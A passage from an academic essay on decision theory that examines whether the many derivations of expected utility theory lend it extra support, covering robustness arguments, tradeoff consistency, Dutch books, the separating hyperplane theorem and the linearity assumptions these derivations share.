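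*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) relies on the same separation in its proposal to score large language models by how far their answers depart from what theorems of this kind require. One test asks a model for the probabilities of related events and calculates the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar of total stakes, that a Dutch book could make from them. The football supporter's prices would score about 3.3 cents, because the 10-cent loss is spread over three one-dollar tickets. A second test, which does not involve probability, uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. It gives the model a series of budgets to spend at varying prices and checks whether any utility function could explain its purchases. A third, based on a theorem published by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito in 2015, asks the model to divide money among securities that each pay out in a different state. The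 model passes if a single prior and a single utility function with diminishing returns can explain all its choices.

Andrews needs the third test because a model could pass the first two and still fail to combine its probabilities with its preferences. Sarin and Wakker's extra axiom rules out this failure. The tests also omit some of the structural axioms, since a finite set of answers can't meaningfully satisfy or violate a condition like continuity. A perfect score would show that some prior and some utility function fit the model's answers, but Andrews stresses that both could be terrible.

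## How much support agreement among derivations can add

Savage's derivation and the chain that runs through von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem both lead to the whole of EU theory. How much more support the theory gets from two derivations, or five, than from one depends on how the premises are related and how well people can judge them. A few small calculations help show why. Their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how credible the premises are.

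### Separate premises

Suppose a reader knows of five sets of premises, each sufficient for EU theory, and gives each set a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that the sets are unrelated, so that learning that one of them was false would not change the reader's confidence in the others. The chance that all five are false is then $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. If even one set is true, EU theory is right, so its probability is at least

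$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

A defender of the convergence argument would like to be able to say that five arguments, each no better than a coin toss on its own, together give near certainty.

Now suppose that every set contains the same premise, which has a probability of 0.6, and that each set as a whole still has a probability of 0.5. If the shared premise is true, the rest of each set must then hold with probability 5/6, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. If the sets are otherwise unrelated, the chance that at least one of them is true is

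$$0.6 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^5\right) \approx 0.60.$$

The reader finds each set just as credible as before, but five sets now give little more support than one. The second derivation raises the figure from 0.50 to 0.58, and all later ones together add less than 0.02.

This limit of 0.60 applies to the support the derivations can provide. EU theory itself may be more probable, because it could be right for other reasons even if the shared premise is false. A reader who gives it a 20% chance in that case would give it an overall probability of 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. But some premises, such as completeness, must be true if EU theory is right. An agent who ranks all options by expected utility has no gaps in preference, so the norm cannot be right unless completeness is also a requirement. Anyone who gives completeness a probability of 0.6 therefore cannot consistently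 give EU theory more than that, and no new derivation of the whole theory can remove this limit.

Five is also a generous count. Savage's route and the chain are related, since both require complete and transitive preferences, and the sure-thing principle is closely related to the independence axiom. Even if they were unrelated, a 0.5 chance for each would give only a 0.75 chance that at least one is right. The chain can also fail at more points, because it adds two axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If their axioms together have a 0.8 chance of being right, and each added axiom independently has the same chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 0.51.

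EU theory is true if any set of premises sufficient for it is true, so a reader who gives five unrelated sets a probability of 0.5 each is already committed to at least 0.97 for the theory before anyone proves the theorems. Suppose this reader had given the theory 0.3, perhaps because of Allais's example. The reader learns from the five theorems that these probabilities are inconsistent, and has to raise the 0.3, lower the 0.5s, or do both. The theorems don't settle which. Someone who is sure that the popular choices in Allais's example are reasonable will conclude that each of the five sets contains a mistake, and will reject the premises of a sixth derivation too.

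### Equivalent premises

Suppose someone finds a second list of axioms that, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is equivalent to EU theory when the chances are known. The two lists are then either both true or both false. If one has a probability of 0.5, so does the other, and the chance that at least one is true is still 0.5, as it would be with fifty such lists.

Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies Savage's postulates P1 to P4. His main additional postulate, P6, requires plenty of states. For a reader who is happy to assume this, accepting Savage's postulates is nearly the same as accepting EU theory for unknown probabilities.

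A second list can still add a fresh judgment of the same content. A person may find the formula for expected utility unappealing but the axioms obvious. The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) argue in *What are axiomatizations good for?* that this is a large part of why axioms are useful. Many people would find it odd to be told to maximise a utility function, especially where their feelings are involved, and might suspect the adviser of relying too much on mathematics and misunderstanding human nature. Most of the same people would accept that their preferences should be complete and transitive. For choices without uncertainty, a theorem shows that the two pieces of advice are equivalent. Gilboa and colleagues call such a theorem a "powerful rhetorical device", by which they mean honest reasoning that convinces a person who may then use it to convince others. They concede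 that such theorems are useless to anyone who can see all tautologies immediately. They also compare them to framing effects, in which a rule that looks unreasonable under one description looks better under another.

Their main historical example is the debate over expected utility theory between 1948 and 1951. The leading economists Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz at first saw no reason to single out expected utility from the many possible ways of ranking gambles. Savage changed their minds, largely through letters and conversations about von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. One of his points was that the independence axiom can be derived from the sure-thing principle. The theory did not yet have a record of successes and failures in economics that could have persuaded them instead.

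So restatements do change expert minds. Whether they should is less clear, because a new wording can hide a difficulty as easily as it can reveal an oversight. Gilboa and colleagues describe a cautionary case in which the independence axiom for lotteries over whole numbers of dollars is weakened to cover only lotteries whose prizes are all prime numbers. The weaker axiom follows from the original, so it is at least as likely to be true, but it looks much more suspicious. Readers have to understand the general idea, think of exceptions, and check that the restriction removes them, and they will wonder why anyone would propose the restriction unless the general axiom had failed. These are sensible reactions to a colleague's proposal, but they show that the plausibility people feel in an axiom does not behave like a probability, which makes it hard to use in the calculations above.

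### Judgments as fallible signals

Two sets of premises are separate if one could be true while the other is false, so equivalent lists of axioms are not separate premises. They may still prompt separate judgments, where one could be mistaken while the other is correct, and these judgments can be evidence. For example, two doctors who read the same X-ray without consulting each other make separate judgments about the same broken bone.

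Suppose five people each assess the premises of a different derivation. Each person has a 0.9 chance of endorsing them if EU theory is right and a 0.3 chance if it is wrong. Each endorsement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of EU theory by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the five judgments are independent, five endorsements multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$. A reader who started at even odds would then be more than 99% confident that EU theory is right.

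Now add a 10% chance that some common cause makes all five people endorse their premises whether or not EU theory is right. The odds are then multiplied only by

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^5}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^5} \approx \frac{0.631}{0.102} \approx 6.$$

The same reader ends up about 86% confident. The five judgments lose most of their evidential force, even though the common cause is probably absent.

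| Endorsements, with no dissent | Odds multiplied by, if there is no common cause | Odds multiplied by, with a 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 |

The last column peaks at four endorsements and then falls, so ten unanimous judgments are worth less than three. Even if EU theory is right, each person has a 10% chance of failing to endorse the premises. A long run without a dissenter therefore suggests that the common cause produced the agreement.

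Several common causes could explain why the derivations agree. One is that theorists choose axioms for their conclusions, as Jeffrey did when he kept an axiom because he needed it. If a theorist discards every axiom that fails to yield expected utility, the remaining axioms will agree. Another is training, since a student who learns EU theory as the standard before meeting any rival may find its axioms natural for that reason. Personal influence is a third. Savage had tried to persuade Samuelson, Marschak and Markowitz, so their endorsements are closer to one signal than to three, but they began as doubters, so a prior liking for the theory cannot explain why they changed their minds. For a field whose members share so many teachers and textbooks, a 10% chance of a common cause seems, if anything, low.

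### Independent lies

Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of agreement for decades. Scientific models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false. When several models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, scientists call the result robust and tend to trust it more. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, examines whether the false assumptions can be independent in the way needed to justify this trust.

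The usual example is a model of predators and prey by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. With $V$ prey and $P$ predators, it consists of two equations:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $a$ is the rate at which predators attack them, $b$ is the efficiency with which predators turn prey into more predators, and $m$ is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of $m/(ab)$ prey and $r/a$ predators. A poison that kills both species at an extra rate $d$ reduces $r$ by $d$ and increases $m$ by $d$, so it raises the average number of prey to $(m+d)/(ab)$ and lowers the average number of predators to $(r-d)/a$.

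These equations assume, among other things, that the prey have nowhere to hide. That is rarely true, but modellers get the same result when they give the prey some cover. The models still share a core assumption that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. One might conclude that this core produces the result and that the convenient but false assumptions don't affect it.

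In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend this reasoning for economics. One of their examples is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fraction of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Later economists assumed instead that transport costs are linear, and also changed the mathematical form of consumers' preferences. They reached the same main conclusion, that industry clusters when transport is cheap, large-scale production saves a lot of money and firms have strong market power. Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that such agreement should raise our confidence as long as the false assumptions don't lead to the same errors. More precisely, they require that, supposing the result is correct, learning that it can be derived with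 one false assumption leaves the modeller about as confident as before that it can be derived with another.

They were replying to Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, who objected in 1993 that agreement proves a result if we know that at least one of the models is true, which we seldom do. Otherwise, agreement may only reflect something the models have in common. The calculation that gave 0.97 has the same structure, except that it relies on a high probability that at least one set of premises is true rather than on knowledge that one is.

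Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) directly attack the 2010 paper in *Buyer beware*, arguing that robustness is a way of discovering hypotheses, not confirming them. However many false assumptions modellers vary, others remain, and no amount of agreement can give a positive probability to an assumption known to be false. They think the way to find out whether a general poison benefits prey is to intervene in a population of predators and prey and observe the result. After that, the models' agreement plays no further part in confirming the claim.

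Harris argues that models with a shared core violate the independence condition that Kuorikoski and colleagues proposed, even if the models have no false assumptions in common. Suppose I step on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, and all of them read 300 pounds. I should believe them, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way. This inference works because my weight causes the readings, I have no reason to suspect an error common to all the scales, and I already knew that scales measure weight, so one correct reading doesn't change what I expect the next scale to show. With models, however, suppose I know that a general poison does benefit prey in some lake, but have no idea why. Learning that the Lotka–Volterra model yields this result should make me more confident that a second model with the same core will yield it too.

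Harris also tries a weaker condition, which assumes that the core causes the result. One model's success is then weaker evidence about the next, but two problems remain. Most models in a family share many false assumptions as well as the core. Where they differ, they may be competing descriptions of the same thing, such as how quickly predators catch prey. If at most one description can be adequate, success with one is a reason to expect failure with the other.

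Dethier disputes a sharp contrast between models and instruments. In *The Unity of Robustness*, he argues that agreement among models can confirm a hypothesis for the same reasons as agreement among experiments, and to a degree that depends on the same factors. If he is right, the disagreement is partly about how much support agreement adds. Overlap among models, like the common cause in the calculation above, reduces the support without necessarily removing it. But people may not notice the overlap. Kuorikoski and colleagues mention a case described by the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which several different models of evolution all implied that selection between groups of organisms has no effect. Wimsatt traced the agreement to an unstated reductionist bias shared by all the models.

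### Learning from a theorem

In *The epistemic status of derivational robustness* (2025), Brian McLoone, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic difficulty. Whether a result follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of logic, and the standard theory of probability describes an ideal reasoner who already gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Learning something that already had a probability of 1 changes no other probability, so this reasoner gains no evidence from discovering that a fifth model yields the same result as the first four. The same would hold for a fifth derivation of EU theory.

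Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), accepts this for ideal reasoners and offers rules for everyone else. Real modellers don't know what follows from their assumptions until they have worked it out, and until then they can be more or less confident that a given assumption is needed for a result. Lehtinen's first rule is that deriving a result from a new combination of assumptions should raise confidence that each of them is needed. The second is that deriving the result without one of the assumptions should lower confidence that it is needed, to zero within the family of models being studied.

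In the predator–prey example, the first model combines the core with the assumption that prey have no cover and some other simplifications. The second model gives the prey cover and keeps the rest. After the first derivation, a modeller could reasonably suspect that the result depended on the lack of cover. The second derivation removes that suspicion and raises confidence that the core is needed. It also raises confidence that the remaining simplifications are needed, until someone varies those too.

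The second rule also prevents irrelevant claims from gaining support by being added to a model. If we add "the moon is made of green cheese" to the model, the result still follows, so the first rule alone would give that claim some support. The second rule removes this support because the result also follows without the claim. How much anyone learns from the second model depends on what they suspected beforehand, so a modeller who always thought the lack of cover irrelevant learns almost nothing, while one who thought it crucial learns a lot. Repeating the same derivation adds no support, although repeating an experiment can.

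An earlier reply to Harris, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, uses her objection to defend robustness. It agrees with her that the 2010 condition fails because the models share the core, so success with one makes success with the next more likely. But anyone who reasons this way has already become more confident that the core leads to the result, which is the benefit robustness was supposed to bring. According to the reply, the argument from coincidence does fail. High confidence in the result would require showing that every false assumption in the family is irrelevant, which modellers can rarely do.

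Under Lehtinen's rules, varying the other assumptions strengthens the link from the common core to the result but gives no direct reason to believe the core. For that, a modeller needs evidence from outside the derivations. If measurements agree with the result, a stronger link means they support the core more strongly. For example, suppose climate models that treat clouds differently all reproduce the warming that thermometers have recorded, and can do so only with rising carbon dioxide. The record then supports their common core, and indirectly supports the further warming they predict from it. Even so, Lehtinen warns that such support may never be very strong.

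### From models to norms

This reasoning applies best to the structural axioms of EU theory, which resemble the convenient falsehoods of a scientific model. A reader could suspect, for example, that Savage's proof yields expected utility only because it assumes P6. By Lehtinen's rules, Abdellaoui and Wakker's proof without P6 should make this reader less worried about the supply of states and more confident that the conclusion depends on some core of the theory, perhaps a condition called tradeoff consistency. This gain doesn't depend on anyone finding the new conditions more attractive than the old ones.

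A reader who doubted the sure-thing principle has gained much less, having learned only that a technical assumption was not responsible for the result. EU theory therefore depends more heavily on the principles already in doubt. Similarly, Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that agreement among a family of economic models would have no value as evidence if the models' core assumptions had no merit of their own. For EU theory, that merit has to come from reasons to think that rationality requires the core assumptions, and the number of derivations does not provide such reasons.

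A stronger link between the core and EU theory can also give people reason to doubt the core. Their judgments about particular choices are the closest thing to data here. If EU theory gives advice that seems right in a wide range of cases, its close connection with the core is a reason to think better of the core. But someone who has considered Allais's example carefully and still finds the popular choices reasonable has reason to think worse of it. Lehtinen notes that evidence against an assumption that every derivation needs is also evidence against the result. The more thoroughly decision theorists show that the result depends only on the core, the harder it becomes to blame an awkward case on any other assumption.

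The chances of 0.9 and 0.3 assumed that people's judgments about axioms are sensitive to whether the axioms are true requirements of rationality. If people would endorse the premises with a chance of 0.9 whether or not EU theory was right, no number of endorsements would change the odds. We can explain why a person's weight affects a scale, and an ecologist can test what a poison does to fish, but it is less clear what would make judgments about axioms sensitive to the truth. Careful reflection may make people sensitive to mistakes in axioms, as it does with mistakes in arithmetic, but in arithmetic there are ways of checking the answer that both sides accept.

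Gilboa and colleagues largely avoid this question by defining a way of behaving as rational for a person if the person would not want to change it after seeing it analysed. Persuasion by axioms then helps to determine what is rational for the person persuaded, and is not only an uncertain sign that EU theory is right. A second derivation, even one with equivalent premises, can matter because it gives the person another analysis to consider. The definition also makes it clearer when a change of wording is legitimate. If someone accepts an axiom in one form but rejects its consequences in another, what is rational for them depends on which attitude they keep after considering both.

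A drawback of Gilboa and colleagues' definition is that rationality may differ from person to person. They allow that someone may understand Savage's axioms and still decline to follow them in decisions about global warming, because any choice of prior probabilities seems arbitrary there. This person is not irrational by their definition. Further derivations of EU theory will make no difference unless one of them contains something the person had not yet considered.

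## The mathematics the derivations have in common

The axioms behind the derivations look quite different, but the proofs are much more alike. De Finetti's axioms are about sums of money, von Neumann and Morgenstern's are about lotteries, and Wald's theorem is about rules for acting on data.

### Utility differences that do not depend on the state

Wakker and Zank (1999), in *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, trace several of the classic theorems to one condition, *tradeoff consistency*. Suppose a street vendor will receive a sum of money that may depend on tomorrow's weather. Write (100, 0) for $100 if it rains and nothing if it is dry. The vendor has two preferences:

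$$(100,\,0) \succ (0,\,120), \qquad (100,\,120) \succ (200,\,0).$$

Each choice is between an extra $100 if it rains and $120 if it stays dry. The extra $100 is worth more than the $120 when it takes the vendor from $0 to $100, but not when it takes the vendor from $100 to $200. The first step must therefore add more utility than the second. The $120 only provides a common comparison for the two steps, and the probability of rain doesn't matter because it applies equally to both.

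We can repeat the measurement in the dry state, using a sum paid in the rain for comparison. Suppose the vendor prefers (0, 200) to (80, 100), but also prefers (80, 0) to (0, 100). The vendor would then give up $80 in the rain for the second $100 in dry weather but not for the first, which reverses the earlier order. Tradeoff consistency forbids such reversals. A vendor might have a reason for one, such as an open-air concert that costs $200 and takes place only in dry weather. EU theory can fit these preferences only by treating $200 with a concert to go to as a different outcome from $200 without one.

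In general, write $\alpha_i f$ for the act $f$ with its outcome in state $i$ changed to $\alpha$. Choices reveal that the step from $\beta$ to $\alpha$ is at least as large as the step from $\delta$ to $\gamma$ if, for some state $i$ and acts $f$ and $g$,

$$\alpha_i f \succsim \beta_i g \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_i g \succsim \gamma_i f.$$

If the second preference is strict, the first step is strictly larger. Tradeoff consistency holds when choices never reveal one step to be both strictly larger than another and no larger than it.

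Wakker and Zank's first theorem, which Wakker had proved in 1984, applies when there are finitely many states (at least two) and the outcomes form a continuum, such as amounts of money. Two statements are then equivalent:

- The agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a continuous utility function and a positive probability for every state.
- The agent's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, and satisfy tradeoff consistency.

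Monotonic means that improving an act's outcome in any state improves the act. The utilities are unique up to scale and zero point, and the probabilities are unique unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

The probabilities appear last, as what Wakker and Zank call a utility-exchange rate between states. Suppose the vendor would just accept losing three units of utility if it stays dry in return for gaining two if it rains. The probability of rain must then be 0.6, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3.

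### How the older axioms imply tradeoff consistency

In Wakker and Zank's version of de Finetti's theorem, preferences are *additive*, meaning that if $f$ is at least as good as $g$, then $f + h$ is at least as good as $g + h$, where $h$ may pay different sums in different states. On their reading, de Finetti's ban on Dutch books amounts to additivity and a preference for more money.

The vendor's first two preferences are not additive. Subtracting (0, 120) from both sides of the first makes (100, −120) better than nothing. Subtracting (100, 120) from both sides of the second makes (100, −120) worse than nothing. The same subtraction works for any sums, so an additive agent ranks steps only by their size in dollars. That size is the same in any weather, so no two measurements can conflict, and tradeoff consistency follows. But additivity also makes utility linear in money, which EU theory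 doesn't require and few people would accept for large sums. Wakker's 1984 theorem began as an attempt to remove this restriction from de Finetti's result.

In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, the outcome in each state is a roulette lottery, and the independence axiom takes the place of additivity. Start from the two preferences that reveal the step from $\beta$ to $\alpha$ to be at least as large as the step from $\delta$ to $\gamma$. Mix both sides of the first, half and half, with $\delta_i g$, and both sides of the second with $\beta_i g$. By independence,

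$$\tfrac12\alpha_i f + \tfrac12\delta_i g \;\succsim\; \tfrac12\beta_i g + \tfrac12\delta_i g \;\succsim\; \tfrac12\beta_i g + \tfrac12\gamma_i f.$$

The two ends differ only in state $i$, since both give an even chance of $f$'s lottery or $g$'s in every other state. By monotonicity, then, an even chance of $\alpha$ or $\delta$ is at least as good as an even chance of $\beta$ or $\gamma$. This comparison no longer involves the state or the measuring stick. A conflicting measurement anywhere else would imply the opposite comparison, and the agent cannot hold both.

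Ramsey had used the same comparison in the 1920s to define a larger difference in utility, with two equally likely states supplying the even chance. Wakker and Zank prove that if these comparisons are complete and transitive, tradeoff consistency holds in his setting too.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agents face lotteries but no states, so Wakker and Zank add two states, which we can picture as the sides of a fair coin. An act is then a pair of lotteries $(f_1, f_2)$, and the agent ranks each pair as it ranks the mixture $\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2$. This ranking inherits the axioms, and independence makes it monotonic, so the result for two states gives an expected utility for every pair. For pairs with the same lottery on both sides, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Wakker and Zank thus reverse the order of Anscombe and Aumann, who derived their result from that theorem.

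They leave Savage out. Their method measures utilities first and needs a rich supply of outcomes, whereas Savage obtains probabilities first and needs a rich supply of states. They write that his theorem could be derived in a similar way with results on qualitative probability, the theory of judgments such as "rain is more likely than snow", but they don't derive it. The central condition in that theory is also additive. *The uses of alternatives in economic theory* (Border 2020) states that one event is at least as likely as another exactly when it remains so after we add to both a third event that overlaps with neither. De Finetti asked whether this and a few simpler conditions guarantee that numerical probabilities fit the judgments. A counterexample by Charles Kraft and colleagues showed that they do not, so Savage needed a further condition, P6. Leaving Savage out is a gap because his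 is one of only two routes to the whole of EU theory. Abdellaoui and Wakker's later proof, which builds utilities directly, narrows that gap.

Many systems of axioms imply tradeoff consistency. Any axioms that yield EU theory must do so, because every agent who maximises expected utility satisfies the condition. Wakker and Zank also show that the proof takes only a few lines and doesn't use continuity. The shared part of these derivations is therefore additivity and independence, together with an orderly ranking, and not the structural axioms.

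### The flat boundary

Much of the remaining mathematics comes from the separating hyperplane theorem. A set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem is roughly that a flat boundary can separate any two convex sets that do not overlap. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line.

To see how this produces probabilities, plot each bet as a point $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the gain in cents if it rains and $y$ is the gain if it is dry. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents. Buying is the point (40, −60) and selling is (−40, 60). If the agent also accepts all multiples of these bets, the accepted points fill the line

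$$0.6x + 0.4y = 0,$$

and adding free gifts of money fills the region above it. Sure losses are the points at which both numbers are negative. The line never enters that region, and its coefficients are the agent's probabilities for rain and no rain.

Now suppose the agent will also pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on dry weather, the point (−50, 50). Adding a ticket on rain gives (−10, −10). The accepted bets now include a sure loss, so no line separates them from the sure losses and no probabilities fit. An agent that accepts all sums and multiples of acceptable bets therefore either is open to a Dutch book or evaluates bets by some set of probabilities.

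The boundary in Wald's theorem works the same way. In the farm example, planting apples and planting carrots correspond to the points (10, 0) and (0, 5), and randomising between them gives the line segment joining these points, which lies on $x + 2y = 10$. Dividing the coefficients, 1 and 2, by their sum gives the prior, 1/3 and 2/3.

The theorem can also supply utilities. The traveller who thinks Bangkok is just as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is indifferent to swapping one for the other. Swapping Bangkok for the gamble adds 3/4 to the probability of Cardiff, subtracts 1 from that of Bangkok and adds 1/4 to that of Amsterdam. Independence lets us add and rescale such swaps as if they were bets. The coefficients of the boundary are the traveller's utilities, which are 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. They fit the traveller's indifference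 because 3/4 × 1 − 1 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.

Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, calls the theorem "where the numbers come from" and argues that the main representation theorems are minor variations on the single principle of avoiding sure loss. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, prove that two of the theories are exactly equivalent if there is a worst act and bets may pay out in several kinds of prize. One theory concerns preferences that obey independence but may leave some pairs of Anscombe and Aumann's acts unranked, and the other concerns sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable. In both, the objects form a *convex cone*, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members.

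The weights given by the boundary can reflect how much a person values money in each state as well as how likely they think that state is. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, but a dollar is worth twice as much to them if it rains because their roof leaks. They will pay up to about 67 cents for a $1 ticket on rain, so the boundary gives rain a weight of 2/3. Nau makes the same point about financial markets. When asset prices leave no opportunity for a sure profit, a probability distribution fits them, but its numbers combine each investor's beliefs with how much that investor values money in each state. Avoiding sure loss guarantees that some weights exist, but treating them as degrees of belief requires the further assumption that a payoff is worth the same in every state.

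### Where linearity enters

The separating hyperplane theorem applies only to convex sets, so each derivation that uses it needs a reason to assume that options combine linearly.

| Setting | What the agent combines | Assumption about the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book | bets | a bundle is worth the sum of its parts |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Anscombe–Aumann | lotteries | mixing both options with the same third one preserves the preference |
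| Wald | policies | in each state, a random choice between policies is worth their average |

The assumption about bets is usually called the *package principle*. As *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) formulates it, an agent that ought to pay $X$ for one bet and $Y$ for another ought to pay $X + Y$ for both.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows how much the Dutch book argument depends on additivity. The football supporter prices a win at 40 cents, a draw at 30, and "wins or draws" at 60. A win ticket and a draw ticket together pay exactly what the combined ticket pays, so it would be inconsistent to value them differently, and the pair should also be worth 60 cents. But consistency alone does not require the pair to be worth 40 + 30. A supporter who values the pair at 60 cents can keep all three prices and refuse the bookmaker's scheme. Pruss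 (2019) similarly distinguishes two ways of valuing a wager. The direct way adds up the values of its parts, which gives 70 cents for the pair. The indirect way weights each possible total payoff by the agent's confidence that it will be the total, which gives 60. The two agree if the agent's confidence obeys the laws of probability, but the usual Dutch book theorem, which is supposed to establish those laws, uses the direct way.

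People do have reasons to value a bundle differently from its parts. In Armendt's example, someone has $2, the bus costs $1 and a cab costs $6. They would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows six, or make the same bet on a five, but not both, because losing both dollars means walking home. Stating the payoffs in utility instead of dollars resolves this case. Armendt adds that someone who gives extra weight to combined losses should already have objected to the assumption that the size of the stakes doesn't matter. This is a good reply, but it covers only bundles worth less than their parts. Someone might also pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks, and Armendt concedes that the argument's other assumptions do not exclude this. Bets can also interfere with one another directly. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that an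 agent who has already bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today has reason to refuse even a favourable one.

Wald's theorem needs randomisation in much the same way. Suppose a third plan for the farmer's field yields 4 apples on the normal farm and 2 on the weird one. Neither crop dominates this plan, and a cautious farmer may like it because it always yields something. But no prior makes it best, because it does at least as well as apples only if the probability of the normal farm is at most 1/4, and at least as well as carrots only if that probability is at least 3/7. The theorem avoids this counterexample because tossing a coin between the crops counts as yielding 5 and 2.5, which dominates the plan. But a farmer afraid of going hungry could reasonably decline a toss that may yield nothing, and then the third plan is an undominated choice that no expected utility maximiser would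 make.

### Whether the core is a discovery or an assumption

A defender of the convergence argument can say that the agreement reveals this shared core. Sums of money, chances and randomised policies are different things, and there are different reasons for treating each of them linearly. Tradeoff consistency is also weaker than the premises that imply it, so rejecting one of those premises need not mean rejecting the core. A reader can reject de Finetti's additivity for large sums, as most people would, and still think that how much better one outcome is than another should not depend on the weather.

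A sceptic can reply that the derivations produce a linear rule because each of them starts with one. Armendt considers this suspicion about representation theorems as well as Dutch books. A critic of the package principle can raise a similar objection to Savage's sure-thing principle. Armendt quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who is sympathetic to both kinds of argument, saying that any serious criticism of Dutch books must question the representation theorems too. Skyrms meant this as a defence of Dutch books, but it also implies that an objection to one argument on this point applies to the other. Armendt thinks they can still help each other. The representation theorem makes the theory general, and the Dutch book gives a reason to regard its probabilities as beliefs, so the two work as parts of one argument and don't provide separate support.

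We can test the two readings by relaxing the premises and seeing what happens to the conclusion. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, treat probability and expected utility together and drop both continuity and the requirement that every gamble have a real number as its price. Their main requirement is coherence. An agent is incoherent if positive amounts of swaps it is willing to make can add up to a loss, or to no gain even though it strictly prefers one of those swaps to its reverse. They do not assume transitivity as an axiom, but a cycle of strict preferences is still incoherent, because swapping around the cycle returns the agent to where it started.

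Any coherent set of preferences can provably be extended to a complete one that expected values represent. These values may include infinitesimals. Suppose a dart lands somewhere on a line, and a ticket pays one unit of utility if the tip hits the exact midpoint. An agent may value this ticket above nothing but below every ordinary positive amount, in which case its expected value is infinitesimal. Infinitesimals can also represent the preferences of an agent who would never exchange $5 for a gamble between $10 and death. If death has a utility of −1, $5 a utility of 0, and $10 a positive infinitesimal utility, then any ordinary chance of death, however small, outweighs the possible gain.

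So the theory can do without continuity if it uses a richer system of numbers. But Pedersen and Alexander still assume that outcomes are measured on a linear utility scale fixed in advance and that gambles can be added and rescaled. In their theory, the expected value of a sum of gambles is the sum of their expected values, much as in de Finetti's.

Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, attacks the linear assumption directly. In the standard theory of acceptable bets, any positive multiple of an acceptable bet is acceptable, and so is the sum of two acceptable bets. According to Wheeler, these two rules encode linear utility, and the case for that is thin apart from "mathematical convenience, which should never be mistaken for a normative principle". He replaces them with a rule for combining bets after a utility function $u$ has transformed their payoffs. If $f$ and $g$ are acceptable,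 so is

$$h = u^{-1}\big(\lambda\,u(f) + \mu\,u(g)\big)$$

for any non-negative $\lambda$ and $\mu$. His theorem is that a bet is acceptable exactly when some fixed linear function of its transformed payoffs is at least zero. If that function is an average weighted by probabilities, the test is whether the bet's expected utility is at least zero.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. An agent who accepts only bets that cannot lose satisfies Wheeler's axioms, but no single weighting of the states describes this agent, because under any weighting some bets that can lose are also acceptable. A single weighting requires something like completeness, a willingness to take one side or the other of every bet. With that added, the conclusion is EU theory again, with linearity in utility instead of money.

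Wheeler's companion paper, *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (2025), gives up adding bets. An investment that gains 50% or loses 40% each year with equal probability has an average return of 5%, but a gain followed by a loss turns $100 into $90. Wheeler therefore combines returns by multiplication, so that two investments with returns $f$ and $g$ together return $(1+f)(1+g) - 1$. Logarithms turn multiplication back into addition, and the test of acceptability becomes whether the expected logarithm of growth is at least zero. For this investment it is about −0.05, so the agent declines. The agent still maximises expected utility, with a logarithmic utility function.

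Nau describes what happens without any such substitute. In one chapter he keeps most of the axioms of subjective probability but drops the rule that acceptable bets may be scaled up without limit. The boundary of the set of acceptable bets can then curve. It is nearly flat close to the agent's present position, and its slope there still gives betting rates for small sums. But if the agent need not satisfy independence either, its attitude to a bet may depend on the source of the uncertainty, as in Ellsberg's urn example, and its preferences need not fit EU theory.

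These results favour the sceptic's account of the mathematics. EU theory does not need continuity or linear utility for money, but it does need options to combine linearly on some scale. Linearity may still be a good assumption, but it needs support other than the agreement between derivations. Money-pump arguments are unusual because they argue for independence instead of assuming it. Armendt mentions an objection by the philosopher Frederic Schick that they also assume that values add up, in this case over a series of payments. Even if Schick is wrong, *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on tree consequentialism, which is open to dispute.

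## Whether choices should ignore what can no longer happen

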